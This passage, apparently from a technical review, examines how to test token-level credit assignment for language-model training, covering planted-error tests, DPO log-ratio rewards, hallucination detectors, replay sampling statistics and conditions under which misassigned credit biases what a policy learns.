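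How to read $L$ depends on the method. Incremental scoring and the log-ratio reward use only the text up to each token, so tokens before the error get identical scores in both versions. If the error is near the end, $L$ will be high almost automatically, and only the scores after the error are informative. Attention-based credit (ABC) can instead make $L$ too low. If the error lowers the score from 2 to 1 and the attention weights stay the same, every token's reward halves, and a span with 10% of the attention gets only 10% of the change.

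Scores can also reasonably change on tokens after the error. In the train example, "arrives at 5 pm" no longer follows once "3 hours" is planted in the correct answer, so a method that also penalizes "5 pm" is responding to a real contradiction. Scores may partly recover after an error, as in the Fibonacci example. It helps to report scores for tokens that depend on the planted error separately from the rest. Another option is to regenerate the text after the edit, but that is a different test.

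### Two demonstrations with the log-ratio reward

In the best-known demonstration, Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts. One poster had asked for $38,000 to $45,000 in a job interview, received an offer of $38,000, and wondered whether to negotiate. The researchers took a correct summary of the post, changed the offer to "250k" and the "entry level position" to a "management position", and coloured each token by its log-ratio reward. Both errors stood out, even though the second came after the first, and the rewards for the other tokens changed little.

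This is one qualitative example. An appendix adds two more, with the false details "busted knee" and "iPhone". The paper gives no numbers for any of the three and calls for a larger study.

Jiang (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, got a less encouraging result with the same training method, DPO. The prompt asked a model to arrange 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order and name the first number. The token rewards were nearly uniform across a good and a bad response, although a few wrong tokens in the bad one, such as "13", got lower rewards. This is also a single example, and Jiang uses it to argue for a competing method. The two responses came from a preference dataset, so they may differ in more than one error.

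DPO adds up the rewards of all tokens, and the sum can consist of one large reward and many small ones. Adding them up therefore doesn't assume that each token contributes equally, although Jiang links the uniform rewards to such an assumption. Rafailov and colleagues prove that log-ratios can represent any token-level reward, up to changes that affect neither the preferences nor the best policy. DPO's formula therefore allows credit to be concentrated on a few tokens, but finding out how often training produces this result would require counting cases across many planted errors.

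### A larger test on medical statements

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MedHal-Loc*, did such a count for hallucination detectors. They took 300 correct statements based on medical research and had a language model plant one error in each. The errors were split equally among swapped names or terms, altered relations, wrong mechanisms, and invented facts, such as a "median overall survival of 27 months". The final test used 295 statements. The study doesn't cover token rewards, but a tester could score them in much the same way.

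Each detector divides a statement into units and ranks them by how likely they are to be wrong. A hit here is any overlap with the planted error, by the top unit for hit@1 or by one of the top three for hit@3. A sentence overlaps an error by luck more often than a short phrase does, so each detector needs its own baseline. If $m_i$ of the $k_i$ units in statement $i$ overlap the error, choosing a unit at random gives an average hit@1 of

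$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{m_i}{k_i}.$$

| Detector | Unit | Hit@1 | Random unit | Hit@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of each clause with the evidence | Clause | 62.0% | 41.7% | 95.6% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which checks consistency with other samples | Sentence | 81.4% | 68.7% | 99.7% |
| FAVA, a model trained to mark errors | Span | 55.3% | 18.8% | – |
| AdaTriple, which checks subject–relation–object triples | Triple | 39.3% | 36.0% | 54.2% |

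FAVA's figure is the share of statements in which any span it marked overlapped the error. It marked about 1.3 spans per statement.

SelfCheckGPT has the highest hit@1, but picking a sentence at random would be right 68.7% of the time. FAVA's hit@1 is much further above chance. The hit@3 figures have no random baseline, and 99.7% is weak evidence because there are so few sentences to choose from.

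AdaTriple, an earlier detector by the same team, was 3.3 points above chance, which is within the margin of error. But it was good at detecting whether a whole response contained a hallucination. A version called AdaTriple+ had an average F1 of 0.609 on five datasets, close to the best detector's 0.611.

AdaTriple ranked triples poorly even when it had extracted one that overlapped the error. In those statements, its top-ranked triple overlapped the error 66% of the time, compared with 61% for a random triple. These figures come from dividing both overall rates by 59.3%, the share of statements in which AdaTriple extracted a triple that overlapped the error. Chen and colleagues blame AdaTriple's failure on this limited coverage rather than on ranking, but the random baseline has the same limit. Poor ranking is the more relevant failure for token rewards, which cover every token and so can't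 miss an error through lack of coverage.

The study matches a unit to an error if they share a word of at least four letters. A unit can therefore count as a hit just because it repeats a word from the error, and a changed number never counts. Matching by character position would avoid both problems.

### Planted errors in reasoning steps

*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,216 mathematics solutions with 83,456 labelled steps. GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions to introduce flaws such as false statements, contradictions between steps and missing conditions. People checked a tenth of the data and judged over 92% of the changes to be correct and reasonable. The solutions average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are flawed, so the test doesn't strictly have one error per response.

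The main score combines F1 for correct steps and F1 for flawed ones. People scored 83.8, the best models 68.8 and random guessing 50. The best process reward model (PRM), with 72 billion parameters, scored 68.2. All the models are from early 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

A tester should report the change in credit on the error together with the change elsewhere, because a method that hardly reacts to anything will easily meet the requirement that credit change little outside the error. For example, the PRM ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the correct steps but caught only 21.2% of the flawed ones, and RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B accepted 95.0% and caught 13.0%.

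One category of planted flaws consists of redundant steps, which are unnecessary but true, so they aren't errors. The 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 50.4 on these, no better than guessing, but 73.7 on false statements. Anyone using the data to test error localization should leave the redundant steps out.

Several PRMs caught planted errors more often when the errors came later in the solution, while proprietary language models asked to check the steps did about equally well at every position. Testers should therefore vary where they put the errors. To test a redistribution method on this data, they could add up its token rewards within each step and compare the totals for the edited solution with those for the correct original.

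### Telling errors from surprising words

Planted errors are often improbable words. Few readers would expect "250k" in a summary of a post about a $38,000 offer, so a method could flag it just because it is unexpected. The same method might miss errors a policy makes in training, since the policy tends to write words it gives a high probability.

While training with DPO, Jiang found that in stretches where a bad response differed from its corrected version, the first token tended to have a low probability and the following tokens much higher ones. Snel and Oh saw something similar in hallucinated spans. A method that only measured how improbable each token was would therefore find the start of many errors without any information about whether the text was true.

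The rarity baseline shows how well surprise alone locates the same planted errors. The tester can also make the errors less surprising by sampling several continuations from the policy at the chosen point and planting a wrong one that the policy produces fairly often.

A further control is to pair each error with a rewrite that keeps the meaning. In the train example, the tester would replace "2 hours" with "3 hours" in one copy and with "120 minutes" in another. Both edits replace the same words, so the original penalty cancels out and the comparison is simply

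$$s(\text{“3 hours”})-s(\text{“120 minutes”}),$$

where $s$ is the total penalty on the replacement. A method that detects the mistake should give a clearly positive difference. One that reacts to any unusual wording will give a difference near zero, or a negative one if the rewrite is the less likely phrase. The two replacements should therefore have similar probabilities under the policy.

This control is especially important for the log-ratio reward. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) compared ordinary reward models with models that score a whole response by its log-ratio. Both kinds started from the same language models and were trained with the same data and loss. In a small experiment, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed with it. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly.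 When the responses were paraphrased, the ordinary reward models still ranked 100% of the pairs correctly, but the log-ratio models ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so the log-ratio models systematically ranked the wrong paraphrase higher.

The explanation lies in how the two kinds of model learn. If training changes only the reward head of an ordinary reward model, one step on a pair $(y^+,y^-)$ changes the score of a new response $\bar y$ in proportion to

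$$\langle h_{\bar y},\;h_{y^+}-h_{y^-}\rangle,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state for a prompt and response. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states, so a paraphrase of the preferred response gains too. In a log-ratio model, tokens compete because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. Making one word likelier takes probability from the alternatives, which include its synonyms, so the reward of a paraphrase can fall.

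The gap was usually smaller in more realistic tests, which used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each kind of model picked the better of two responses.

| Training data | Test data | Ordinary reward model | Log-ratio model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
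| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Log-ratio models were not always worse, since they did better on mathematics and code after training on chat. Razin and colleagues tested only the ranking of whole responses, not whether token scores locate errors. But a log-ratio score is the sum of its token rewards, so if a paraphrase reverses the ranking, some token rewards must have changed even though the meaning hasn't. "250k" might get a low reward because it is false or because preference training made other words more likely in its place. The salary example included no paraphrase, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

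### Rewards whose deciding tokens are known

Some rewards depend on known tokens by design, so the tester doesn't have to plant an error. For instance, a format reward may only check whether a response has the required tags, so the credit for that reward belongs on the tags.

Zhai and colleagues reported results of this kind in October 2026 for MRTPO, their method for training on several rewards at once. It estimates which tokens matter to a reward by running the policy over its own response twice, once with that reward's rule or reference answer in the prompt and once without. If $p_t$ and $p_t'$ are the two next-token distributions at position $t$, the relevance of the token is

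$$q_t=\sqrt{\mathrm{JS}(p_t\,\|\,p_t')/\ln 2},$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The result is 0 if the information makes no difference to the prediction, and it can't exceed 1.

In a tool-calling task, the tags around the model's reasoning received three times their share of the relevance for the format reward. The researchers also examined 192 responses from each of two models. The prompts contained several instructions, and a program checked each instruction by reading a known part of the response. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a required closing phrase made up 4.4% of the tokens and received 39.6% of the relevance. Across all the instructions this model followed, the parts the programs read made up 10.1% of the tokens and received 27.6% of the relevance. Those parts received well more than they would under uniform credit, but nearly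 three quarters of the relevance fell on other tokens.

The closing phrase would get an even smaller share of the actual credit, $0.5\times4.4+0.5\times39.6=22\%$, because MRTPO spreads half of each advantage evenly over the response.

When a response broke an instruction, relevance tended to move to where the missing content should have been. If quotation marks were missing, for example, it moved to the opening token. One way to handle omissions may therefore be to treat that position as the error's location.

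Models also learned the format faster with MRTPO. After 10 steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with MRTPO used the right format in 97% of benchmark cases, compared with 4% for GRPO and 2% for GDPO, a variant that normalizes each reward separately. But the other methods soon caught up. MRTPO took a median of 13 steps to reach a training format reward of 0.8, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO.

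In a separate task on writing database queries, Zhai and colleagues shuffled the token weights within each response. Average accuracy fell from 73.2% to 71.0%, slightly below the 71.6% for GDPO's uniform credit. The gain therefore depended on which tokens got the weight.

MRTPO's task is easier than splitting a reward model's score, because the policy's prompt includes the rule. A tester could still use the idea for redistribution methods by training a small reward model on pairs in which only the preferred response has the right tags. Once the deletion test confirms that the reward model relies on the tags, any credit assigned to other tokens is an error introduced by the redistribution method.

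### Planted errors and natural ones

Chen and colleagues describe planted errors as a necessary-condition test, since a method that can't find one clean, isolated error is unlikely to find messier ones. A failure is informative if the reward model's score fell when the tester planted the error. A pass shows much less, because the errors a policy makes on its own can be more plausible, affect everything after them, and have no clear location.

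The last problem was common in the medical data. Three language models marked the errors in 40 real hallucinations and agreed closely, with an average F1 of 0.87. A human expert then reviewed 18 of the marked spans and fully accepted only one. Most of the hallucinations reversed the conclusion of the source, so no particular phrase was the error. A test that plants swapped names and numbers leaves out such cases.

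Language models may also be poor at imitating natural mistakes. Jiang created preference pairs by having GPT-4 either correct a bad response using a good one as a guide, or damage a good response using a bad one as a guide. The corrected responses had a similarity of 0.88 to the real good ones, but the damaged responses had a similarity of only 0.73 to the real bad ones. Training on the damaged responses also gave worse results.

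This suggests running the procedure in reverse. The tester would start with a response containing a model's mistake, have a person correct only the wrong words, and compare the token scores before and after. The location would still be known, and the error would be one a model made rather than a planted one. This works only when a small correction repairs the response, so it wouldn't help with most of the medical hallucinations.

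## Changing a token and regenerating the rest

Replay measures outcome credit directly by sampling new endings from the policy. Outcome credit is how much an error affected the policy's chance of success, which a tester can't determine from the error's location alone. A reliable estimate for a single token takes hundreds of endings, and published studies often use far fewer.

### The formula and the number of samples

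1. Cut the response just before token $t$, which leaves the prompt $x$ and the prefix $y_{<t}$.
2. Add the original token $a$ and sample $K$ endings from the policy.
3. Return to the same prefix, add an alternative $a'$ and sample $K$ more.
4. Grade every finished response and subtract the averages.

$$\hat\Delta_t=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(x,y_{<t},a,c_k)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(x,y_{<t},a',c'_k)$$

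Here $c_k$ and $c'_k$ are the sampled endings, and $R$ is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a tester cuts the train example after "The trip takes" and generates $K=4$ endings after "3" and four after "2". One ending after "3" reaches 5 pm and three after "2" do, so the estimate is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. With $K=4$, the estimate can take only nine values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

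Small differences disappear at this resolution. If the true success rates are 60% and 50%, the estimate has the right sign 48% of the time, the wrong sign 26% of the time, and is exactly zero in the remaining 26%. To detect this difference of 0.1 with 80% probability, using the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about

$$K=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times0.4+0.5\times0.5)}{0.1^2}\approx 384$$

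endings per branch. For success rates of 95% and 85%, about 137 would be enough, because outcomes vary less when success is nearly certain.

The result also depends on the alternative. If the tester replaces "3" with "three", the policy will probably repeat its mistake, and the error will seem harmless. One solution is to draw several alternatives from the policy's own distribution, leaving out the original token. If $\Delta_t$ is the average difference from these alternatives, the token's advantage is

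$$A_t=(1-\pi(a\mid x,y_{<t}))\,\Delta_t,$$

because the policy's average choice already includes $a$ itself. A token that the policy picks 99% of the time therefore can't have an advantage larger than 0.01 in either direction, whatever follows it.

### Errors with little credit and harmless choices with a lot

Replay discards everything after the chosen token and has the policy regenerate it. In the train example, this removes "6 pm", and the policy may write something else. Editing a token but keeping the later text shows only how the edit changes the reward model's output.

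Regenerating the rest gives the policy a chance to recover from an error. Ko and colleagues show a solution in which the model's estimated success rate dropped sharply twice, from 69% to 34% and later from 44% to 16%. The model then wrote "But wait" and began correcting its arithmetic, and the rate rose to 80%. Of the 358 solutions in which they found at least one sharp drop, 32% still ended with the right answer. If a policy reliably caught its mistakes, a real error would receive almost no outcome credit.

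Conversely, a token can have negative outcome credit without being an error. Suppose a policy can start solving a quadratic equation by factoring or by using the formula, both of which are valid. If it succeeds 50% of the time with factoring and 80% with the formula, the token that starts the factoring has an outcome credit of −0.3. Replay results are therefore a poor substitute for error marks.

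Differences between plausible tokens are usually smaller than that. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 500 positions in mathematical solutions, nearly all from the 5% where a 1.7-billion-parameter model was least sure of the next token. They sampled 128 endings for every candidate token with a probability of at least 1%, for a total of 347,520. The best and worst candidates at a position differed by 7.3 percentage points on average, and by more than 14.1 points at a tenth of the positions.

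Even these figures are too high, because sampling noise widens the gap between the best and worst estimates. With 128 endings each, five tokens that all have a true success rate of 50% would still show an average gap of about 10 points. The measured average can be lower than that because estimates of success rates near 0% or 100% vary less.

The model's own token probabilities hardly predicted which candidate was better, with an AUC of 0.51 on pairs whose measured success rates differed by at least 8 points. Noise in the measured rates limits how well any predictor could do, but the result gives no reason to use a token's rarity as a stand-in for its outcome credit.

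### False alarms in a search for decisive tokens

Regenerating the rest of a response from every token takes a lot of compute. With $K$ endings per position, a response of $T$ tokens requires about $KT^2/2$ new tokens, or 8 million for $T=500$ and $K=64$. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 GPU-hours to do this for 1,610 solutions. Lin and colleagues reduce the compute by training one model on correct solutions and another on wrong ones, then comparing the probabilities the two models give each token.

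Ko and colleagues call a token a cliff if the estimated success rate falls from $\hat p_{t-1}$ to $\hat p_t$ by more than

$$0.1+1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1})+\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{64}}.$$

The required drop is between 0.18 and 0.24, depending on the two rates. Some of the 709 identified cliffs must be noise. Where the true success rate stays at 50%, chance alone produces a large enough drop at about 0.3% of tokens, or about 1.5 false alarms per 500 tokens.

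About 29% of the cliffs were tokens to which the model had given a probability above 99%. Because of the limit on advantages, these tokens can't have lowered the success rate by more than 0.01. The paper treats these "deterministic cliffs" as a separate type of failure, but sampling noise is a likelier explanation.

New samples confirm that many of the other cliffs are real. For the first cliff in each wrong solution, Ko and colleagues sampled new endings from just before and just after the token. With Llama-3.1-8B on school problems, the success rate was 60% before the cliff and 23% after it. But in 10 of the 19 combinations of model and benchmark, the average drop on the new samples was below 0.18, although every original drop was at least that large. Several combinations had only a handful of solutions. Selecting the largest of many noisy estimates overstates the effect, so anyone who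 uses replay to select tokens needs new samples to measure their effect.

### When identical replays disagree

*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, from June 2026, examines a different source of noise. Feeding a text back to the model doesn't exactly restore the state the model was in when it wrote that text, though most replay studies assume it does. Rounding in the calculations depends on which other requests the hardware processes at the same time and on how it divides up the text, so the next-token probabilities change slightly. That can be enough to change which token is chosen, and everything after that token may then differ.

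The study used school mathematics problems and looked only at positions where the two likeliest tokens had similar probabilities. It made three passes with the same random seeds:

1. Resume from the internal state that the inference software had stored while generating the response.
2. Repeat the first pass exactly.
3. Clear the stored state and feed the text back in.

The main measure is how often an estimate's sign (positive, zero or negative) differed from its sign in the first pass, excluding positions where all three passes gave zero. The study also selected the tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5 in either direction and measured how much the selections overlapped, using the same ratio as for error spans.

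| Setting | Sign differs, exact repeat | Sign differs, text fed back | Overlap, exact repeat | Overlap, text fed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, K = 4 | 15.1% | 33.8% | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, K = 8 | 10.4% | 35.7% | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, K = 16 | 23.0% | 36.8% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, likeliest token at every step, K = 1 | 13.8% | 40.2% | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| GRPO-trained 7B model, K = 4 | 9.1% | 35.4% | 0.88 | 0.66 |
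| Phi-4-mini, K = 4 | 20.8% | 48.6% | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, K = 4, batch-invariant kernels | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Two identical passes disagreed on 9% to 23% of the estimates, and feeding the text back added another 14 to 28 percentage points of disagreement. Both effects disappeared in a run with batch-invariant kernels, which do the arithmetic in the same order whatever else the hardware is processing. All three passes were identical in that run, though it covered only 10 problems and 106 eligible estimates.

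Most of the changes were between zero and a nonzero value. At most 6.2% of the estimates switched between positive and negative. Feeding the text back shifted the average estimate by only −0.011 (confidence interval −0.029 to 0.006), so averages over many tokens are largely safe. Selecting individual tokens is riskier because a small change can move an estimate across the threshold.

The study also covers only one set of problems, one inference engine and one type of GPU, and it doesn't test whether two passes that feed the text back agree with each other. It therefore doesn't show that feeding text back makes an estimate less accurate. The new endings may be an equally good sample.

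Sampling noise is also larger than any of these effects. The three passes shared their random seeds, which removes most of this noise. If both tokens had a true success rate of 50%, two $K=4$ estimates with different seeds would disagree about 71% of the time by the study's measure. Batch-invariant kernels make an estimate repeatable, but four samples are still too few.

Small samples are a particular problem for methods that use replay to decide which tokens to train on. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) starts from a correct solution and replaces the token at each position with other likely tokens. It then completes the solution from each replacement by choosing the most likely token at every step, and marks the original token as critical if every alternative leads to a wrong answer. Each alternative gets only one completion, so the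 method can't distinguish a token that always leads to a wrong answer from one that does so half the time.

### Credit estimates without new samples

*RREDCoT* tries to approximate replay without generating anything. It divides a solution into segments and looks at how each one changes the probability that the model assigns to a known answer $y^*$ and a known reference solution $u^*$. If $u_{\le t}$ is the solution up to the end of segment $t$, the segment's credit is proportional to

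$$\big[P(y^*\mid x,u_{\le t})-P(y^*\mid x,u_{<t})\big]+\big[P(u^*\mid x,u_{\le t})-P(u^*\mid x,u_{<t})\big].$$

To test this, the researchers had a 4-billion-parameter model solve the 500 problems of a mathematics benchmark, cut each solution at up to 40 points, and sampled 20 endings from each cut. The sampling took about 80 GPU-hours, while computing the credits took 0.3. The credits correlated fairly well with the sampled values, especially late in the solutions, but the paper only plots the correlations and doesn't state coefficients.

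Two ordinary attribution methods correlated strongly with each other but captured something different from the sampled values. One removed a segment and measured how much the probability of the later text changed. The other used the size of the gradient at the input embeddings. The paper concludes that such methods are poorly suited to assigning credit, and speculates that the same applies to attention weights.

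This is weaker evidence against the redistribution methods than it seems, because both attribution methods explained why the model wrote the later text and neither used the reward. ABC and the reward-model version of gradient attribution instead split a score that at least depends on the quality of the response. *RREDCoT* also had access to the right answer and a worked solution, which the attribution methods lacked.

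The paper reports that the standard deviation of the sampled values fell below 0.1 after about five endings. But at a success rate of 50%, five endings would give a standard deviation of 0.22. The lower figure is possible only if the success rate at most cuts was close to 0% or 100%, so five endings wouldn't be enough at the uncertain positions where credit matters most.

### Masking a span and keeping the rest

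Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, also avoid regenerating text. They replace a span of the reasoning, such as one calculation, with padding tokens, keep everything after it, and measure how much less likely the response's final answer becomes. If $r$ is the reasoning, $z$ the answer and $r_{s\leftarrow\varnothing}$ the reasoning with span $s$ masked, the span's importance is

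$$I(s)=\log P(z\mid x,r)-\log P(z\mid x,r_{s\leftarrow\varnothing}).$$

Because $z$ is the answer the response gives, a span can be important for producing a wrong answer. Over 13,737 spans, the average importance was 221 in correct solutions and 235 in wrong ones. The scores therefore barely distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. They are also surprisingly large, since the log-probability of a short number should not fall by hundreds of units. Only the ranking of spans seems usable.

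Keeping the later text can also make a step look unimportant, because the model can copy the step's result from that text. In a solution about a buffet, the calculation "36 − 10 + 2 = 28" had the lowest importance of any step. Khandoga and colleagues explain that the final subtraction is mechanical once the earlier numbers are known. But the next line of the solution, which a replay would also have removed, repeats that Oliver can eat 28 dishes, so the model could copy the answer from there.

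For 3.5% of the spans, which Khandoga and colleagues call distractors, masking made the answer *more* likely. Distractors were somewhat more common in correct solutions (about 4.9% of spans) than in wrong ones (3.2%). The researchers link distractors to failure because 76% were in wrong solutions, but 83% of all the spans came from wrong solutions. They also warn that the padding may distort all of the scores, and the deletion test has the same risk.

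Masking may still find useful structure. Chains of calculations were 11 times as common among the most important spans as among the least important. Training with these weights raised accuracy on school mathematics by 0.8 to 1.1 points over uniform credit in three small models, and reversing the weights made results worse than uniform credit. The method did not improve results on programming tasks.

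### Replacing high-credit and low-credit tokens

A tester can check a method's token scores by replacing the tokens it marks as important and seeing whether this changes outcomes more than replacing other tokens does. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) found that replacing its critical tokens improved accuracy much more than replacing random ones. But random tokens are an easy comparison, because at many positions the policy has only one sensible choice.

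*How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) used a stricter control. Its method trains agents that act in simulated environments by writing short commands. It gives each command a credit, then divides that credit among the command's tokens by comparing each token's probability under the policy with its probability under a copy that is also shown what the command led to. Tokens that are more likely under the copy than under the policy get a larger share of positive credit, while tokens that are less likely get a larger share of negative credit.

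They tested the shares on 500 commands with positive credit and 500 with negative credit, all from household tasks in the text-based simulator ALFWorld. For each command, they replaced the quarter of tokens with the largest shares, let the agent continue, and recorded whether it completed the task. They then did the same for the quarter with the smallest shares. Each replacement was a random word of the same part of speech and similar frequency.

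| How the tokens were grouped | Positive-credit commands: gap | AUC | Negative-credit commands: gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By credit share | −13.7 points | 0.65 | +7.9 points | 0.60 |
| By surprisal only | −4.8 points | 0.53 | +2.3 points | 0.52 |
| By credit share, with surprisal matched | −10.2 points | 0.62 | +6.1 points | 0.58 |

The gap is the success rate after replacing the high group minus the rate after replacing the low group. The rarity baseline uses surprisal, a token's negative log-probability. The AUC measures how well the change in outcome predicts which group the tester replaced.

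As expected, replacing high-share tokens hurt good commands more, and helped bad ones more, than replacing other tokens. Matching for surprisal reduced the gaps by about a quarter, so unexpected words explain some of the effect but not most of it. With 500 commands and one continuation per replacement, the standard error of each unmatched gap is probably about 3 points. Both gaps exceed that, the 13.7-point gap by much more than the 7.9-point gap.

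With an AUC of 0.62, the individual outcomes are also only weakly informative. Verbs and object names probably have large shares and matter most to a command. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their controls don't fully rule this out.

They separately checked the credit of whole commands against 16 new continuations, and the signs matched 84.2% of the time. But passing these tests didn't guarantee better training. In ALFWorld, where the replacement test took place, agents trained with equal shares for all tokens succeeded about as often (92.2%) as agents trained with the method's shares (92.0%). The method's shares helped in two other environments, by 1.6 and 2.1 points.

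### A protocol for testing token rewards

A tester with a limited budget learns more by comparing groups of tokens than by trying to establish the credit of each one.

1. Take one token from each of many responses, half with heavy penalties and half with light ones. Match the two groups for surprisal, position and kind of word, and fix the groups before sampling any endings.
2. Draw each alternative from the policy, leaving out the original token. Count alternatives that merely reword it separately.
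3. Sample one ending per branch for about 800 tokens in each group. This is enough to detect a difference of 0.1 between the groups' average outcome credit with 80% probability. It takes 3,200 endings, which would be enough to test only four tokens individually.
4. Let every ending finish. *RREDCoT* reports that cutting endings short discards many that would have reached the right answer.
5. Use batch-invariant kernels if possible. Otherwise, repeat the whole pass with the same seeds to measure the numerical noise. In either case, repeat it with new seeds to see whether the result holds.
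6. Report the difference between the group averages, with a confidence interval from resampling whole responses.
7. Make a claim about a single token only after sampling several hundred new endings per branch, and check that its estimated advantage is no larger than $1-\pi(a\mid x,y_{<t})$.

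## When misplaced credit changes what the policy learns

Assigning credit to the wrong tokens makes training noisier but doesn't change what the policy learns on average if the rewards add up to the right score, there is no discounting, and each token's reward depends only on the text up to that token. If a token's reward also depends on later text, as with attention or Shapley values computed on the finished response, training can favour the worse of two tokens even if the total is right.

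### Why wrong credit can cancel out

PPO and similar methods multiply a token's gradient by the sum of the rewards from that token onward, because a token can influence what comes after it but nothing before it. If the rewards add up to the total score $R$, the sum for token $t$ is

$$G_t=\sum_{s\ge t}r_s=R-B_t,\qquad B_t=\sum_{s<t}r_s.$$

$B_t$ is the credit that earlier tokens have already received. Two splits of the same score differ only in $B_t$.

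Suppose each reward $r_s$ depends only on the prompt and the text up to token $s$. Call this the prefix condition. $B_t$ is then a fixed number before the policy chooses token $t$, and its average contribution to the gradient is

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid x,y_{<t})\,B_t\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid x,y_{<t})=B_t\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid x,y_{<t})=B_t\,\nabla 1=0.$$

The first step uses $\pi\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$, and the last holds because the probabilities add up to 1. $B_t$ therefore acts as a baseline, like the value prediction that PPO subtracts. A bad baseline still makes updates noisier, so training needs more samples.

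If the rewards of earlier tokens depend on later text, $B_t$ can differ between the candidates for token $t$, and it no longer cancels. For two candidates $a$ and $a'$, training in effect compares

$$\Delta_t-\big(\mathbb{E}[B_t\mid x,y_{<t},a]-\mathbb{E}[B_t\mid x,y_{<t},a']\big),$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the outcome credit of $a$ over $a'$. The part in brackets is the bias. If $a$ is the better token and the bias is larger than $\Delta_t$, training favours $a'$.

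### An example with two tokens

Suppose a policy has written a prefix and can finish the response with token c, for a score of 1.0, or token d, for a score of 0.6. If a method gives the last token 30% of the score for c but 90% for d, the last token's reward is 0.30 for c and 0.54 for d, so training makes d more likely. The remaining 0.70 or 0.06 goes to the prefix, which the policy has already written. The token rewards in each response still add up to its score, so checking the totals would not reveal the problem.

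Now suppose the method always gives the prefix a credit of 5, whichever token follows. The last token then gets 1.0 − 5 = −4.0 if it is c and 0.6 − 5 = −4.4 if it is d. This credit describes the response very poorly, but c still gets 0.4 more than d.

A tester can measure the bias using endings from a replay test. For each ending, the tester scores the finished response and adds up the rewards of the tokens before the cut. The bias is the difference between the average sum for endings that start with $a$ and the average sum for endings that start with $a'$. It never affects the first token of a response, because no credit comes before that token.

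### Which splits meet the condition

| Split | Does a token's reward depend on later text? | What token $t$'s gradient gets |
|---|---|---|
| Whole score on the last token | No | $R$ |
| Incremental scoring | No | $R-r(x,y_{\le t-1})$ |
| Log-ratio reward from a fixed model | No | The log-ratios from $t$ onward |
| Equal shares | Yes, through the final length | $R\,(T-t+1)/T$ |
| Attention-based credit (ABC) | Yes | $R$ times the attention on tokens from $t$ onward |
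| Shapley values, SHAP, LIME, gradients | Yes | The attributions from $t$ onward |

Dividing a response's score equally among its tokens can teach the policy to prefer longer or shorter responses even when length doesn't affect the score. Suppose the policy has written 50 tokens and will get a score of 2 however it continues. If it stops at 100 tokens, the tokens after the first 50 receive half the score, or 1.0. If it goes on to 200 tokens, they receive three quarters, or 1.5, so training favours the longer ending. With a score of −2, it favours the shorter one. GRPO avoids this problem because it gives every token the advantage of the whole response instead of a share of it.

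Some methods multiply each token's GRPO advantage by a positive weight, as Zhai and colleagues do, and don't add up later rewards. If the weight depends only on the text before the token, it changes how fast the policy learns at that point but not which token it learns to prefer. A weight that depends on the token itself or on later text can change the preference too.

### Claims that the best policy stays the same

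Chan and colleagues argue that a policy that is optimal for the ABC rewards is also optimal for the original score. They rely on a theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999. Under this theorem, if there is no discounting, adding a reward of $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$ doesn't change which policy is best. Here the state is the text so far, and $\Phi$, the potential, can be any function of it.

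The proof uses $\Phi(s)=R\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_i$, where $t$ is the last token written, but both the score $R$ and the attention weights $\alpha_i$ come from the finished response. Chan and colleagues take this to be the response the policy would write from $s$, which is unique if the policy always picks the likeliest token. Suppose that token is c in the example, where $\Phi$ is 0.70 before the choice. After c, $\Phi$ is 1.0, so the theorem requires a reward of 0.30, which ABC gives. After d, $\Phi$ is 0.6, so the theorem requires −0.10, but ABC gives 0.54. The argument therefore fails when the policy picks a token other than its usual one, and policy-gradient training relies on such picks to learn which tokens are better. The paper suggests averaging over completions when the policy samples its tokens, but that potential doesn't match the ABC rewards either.

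The formal claim covers a version of ABC that adds the attention rewards to the full score on the last token. This makes a reversal less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the last token gets 5% of the attention with c and 95% with d, its reward is 0.05 + 1.0 = 1.05 with c and 0.57 + 0.6 = 1.17 with d, so d still gets the higher reward.

The best policy stays the same because this version doubles every response's total, but the updates to later tokens aren't based on comparing totals.

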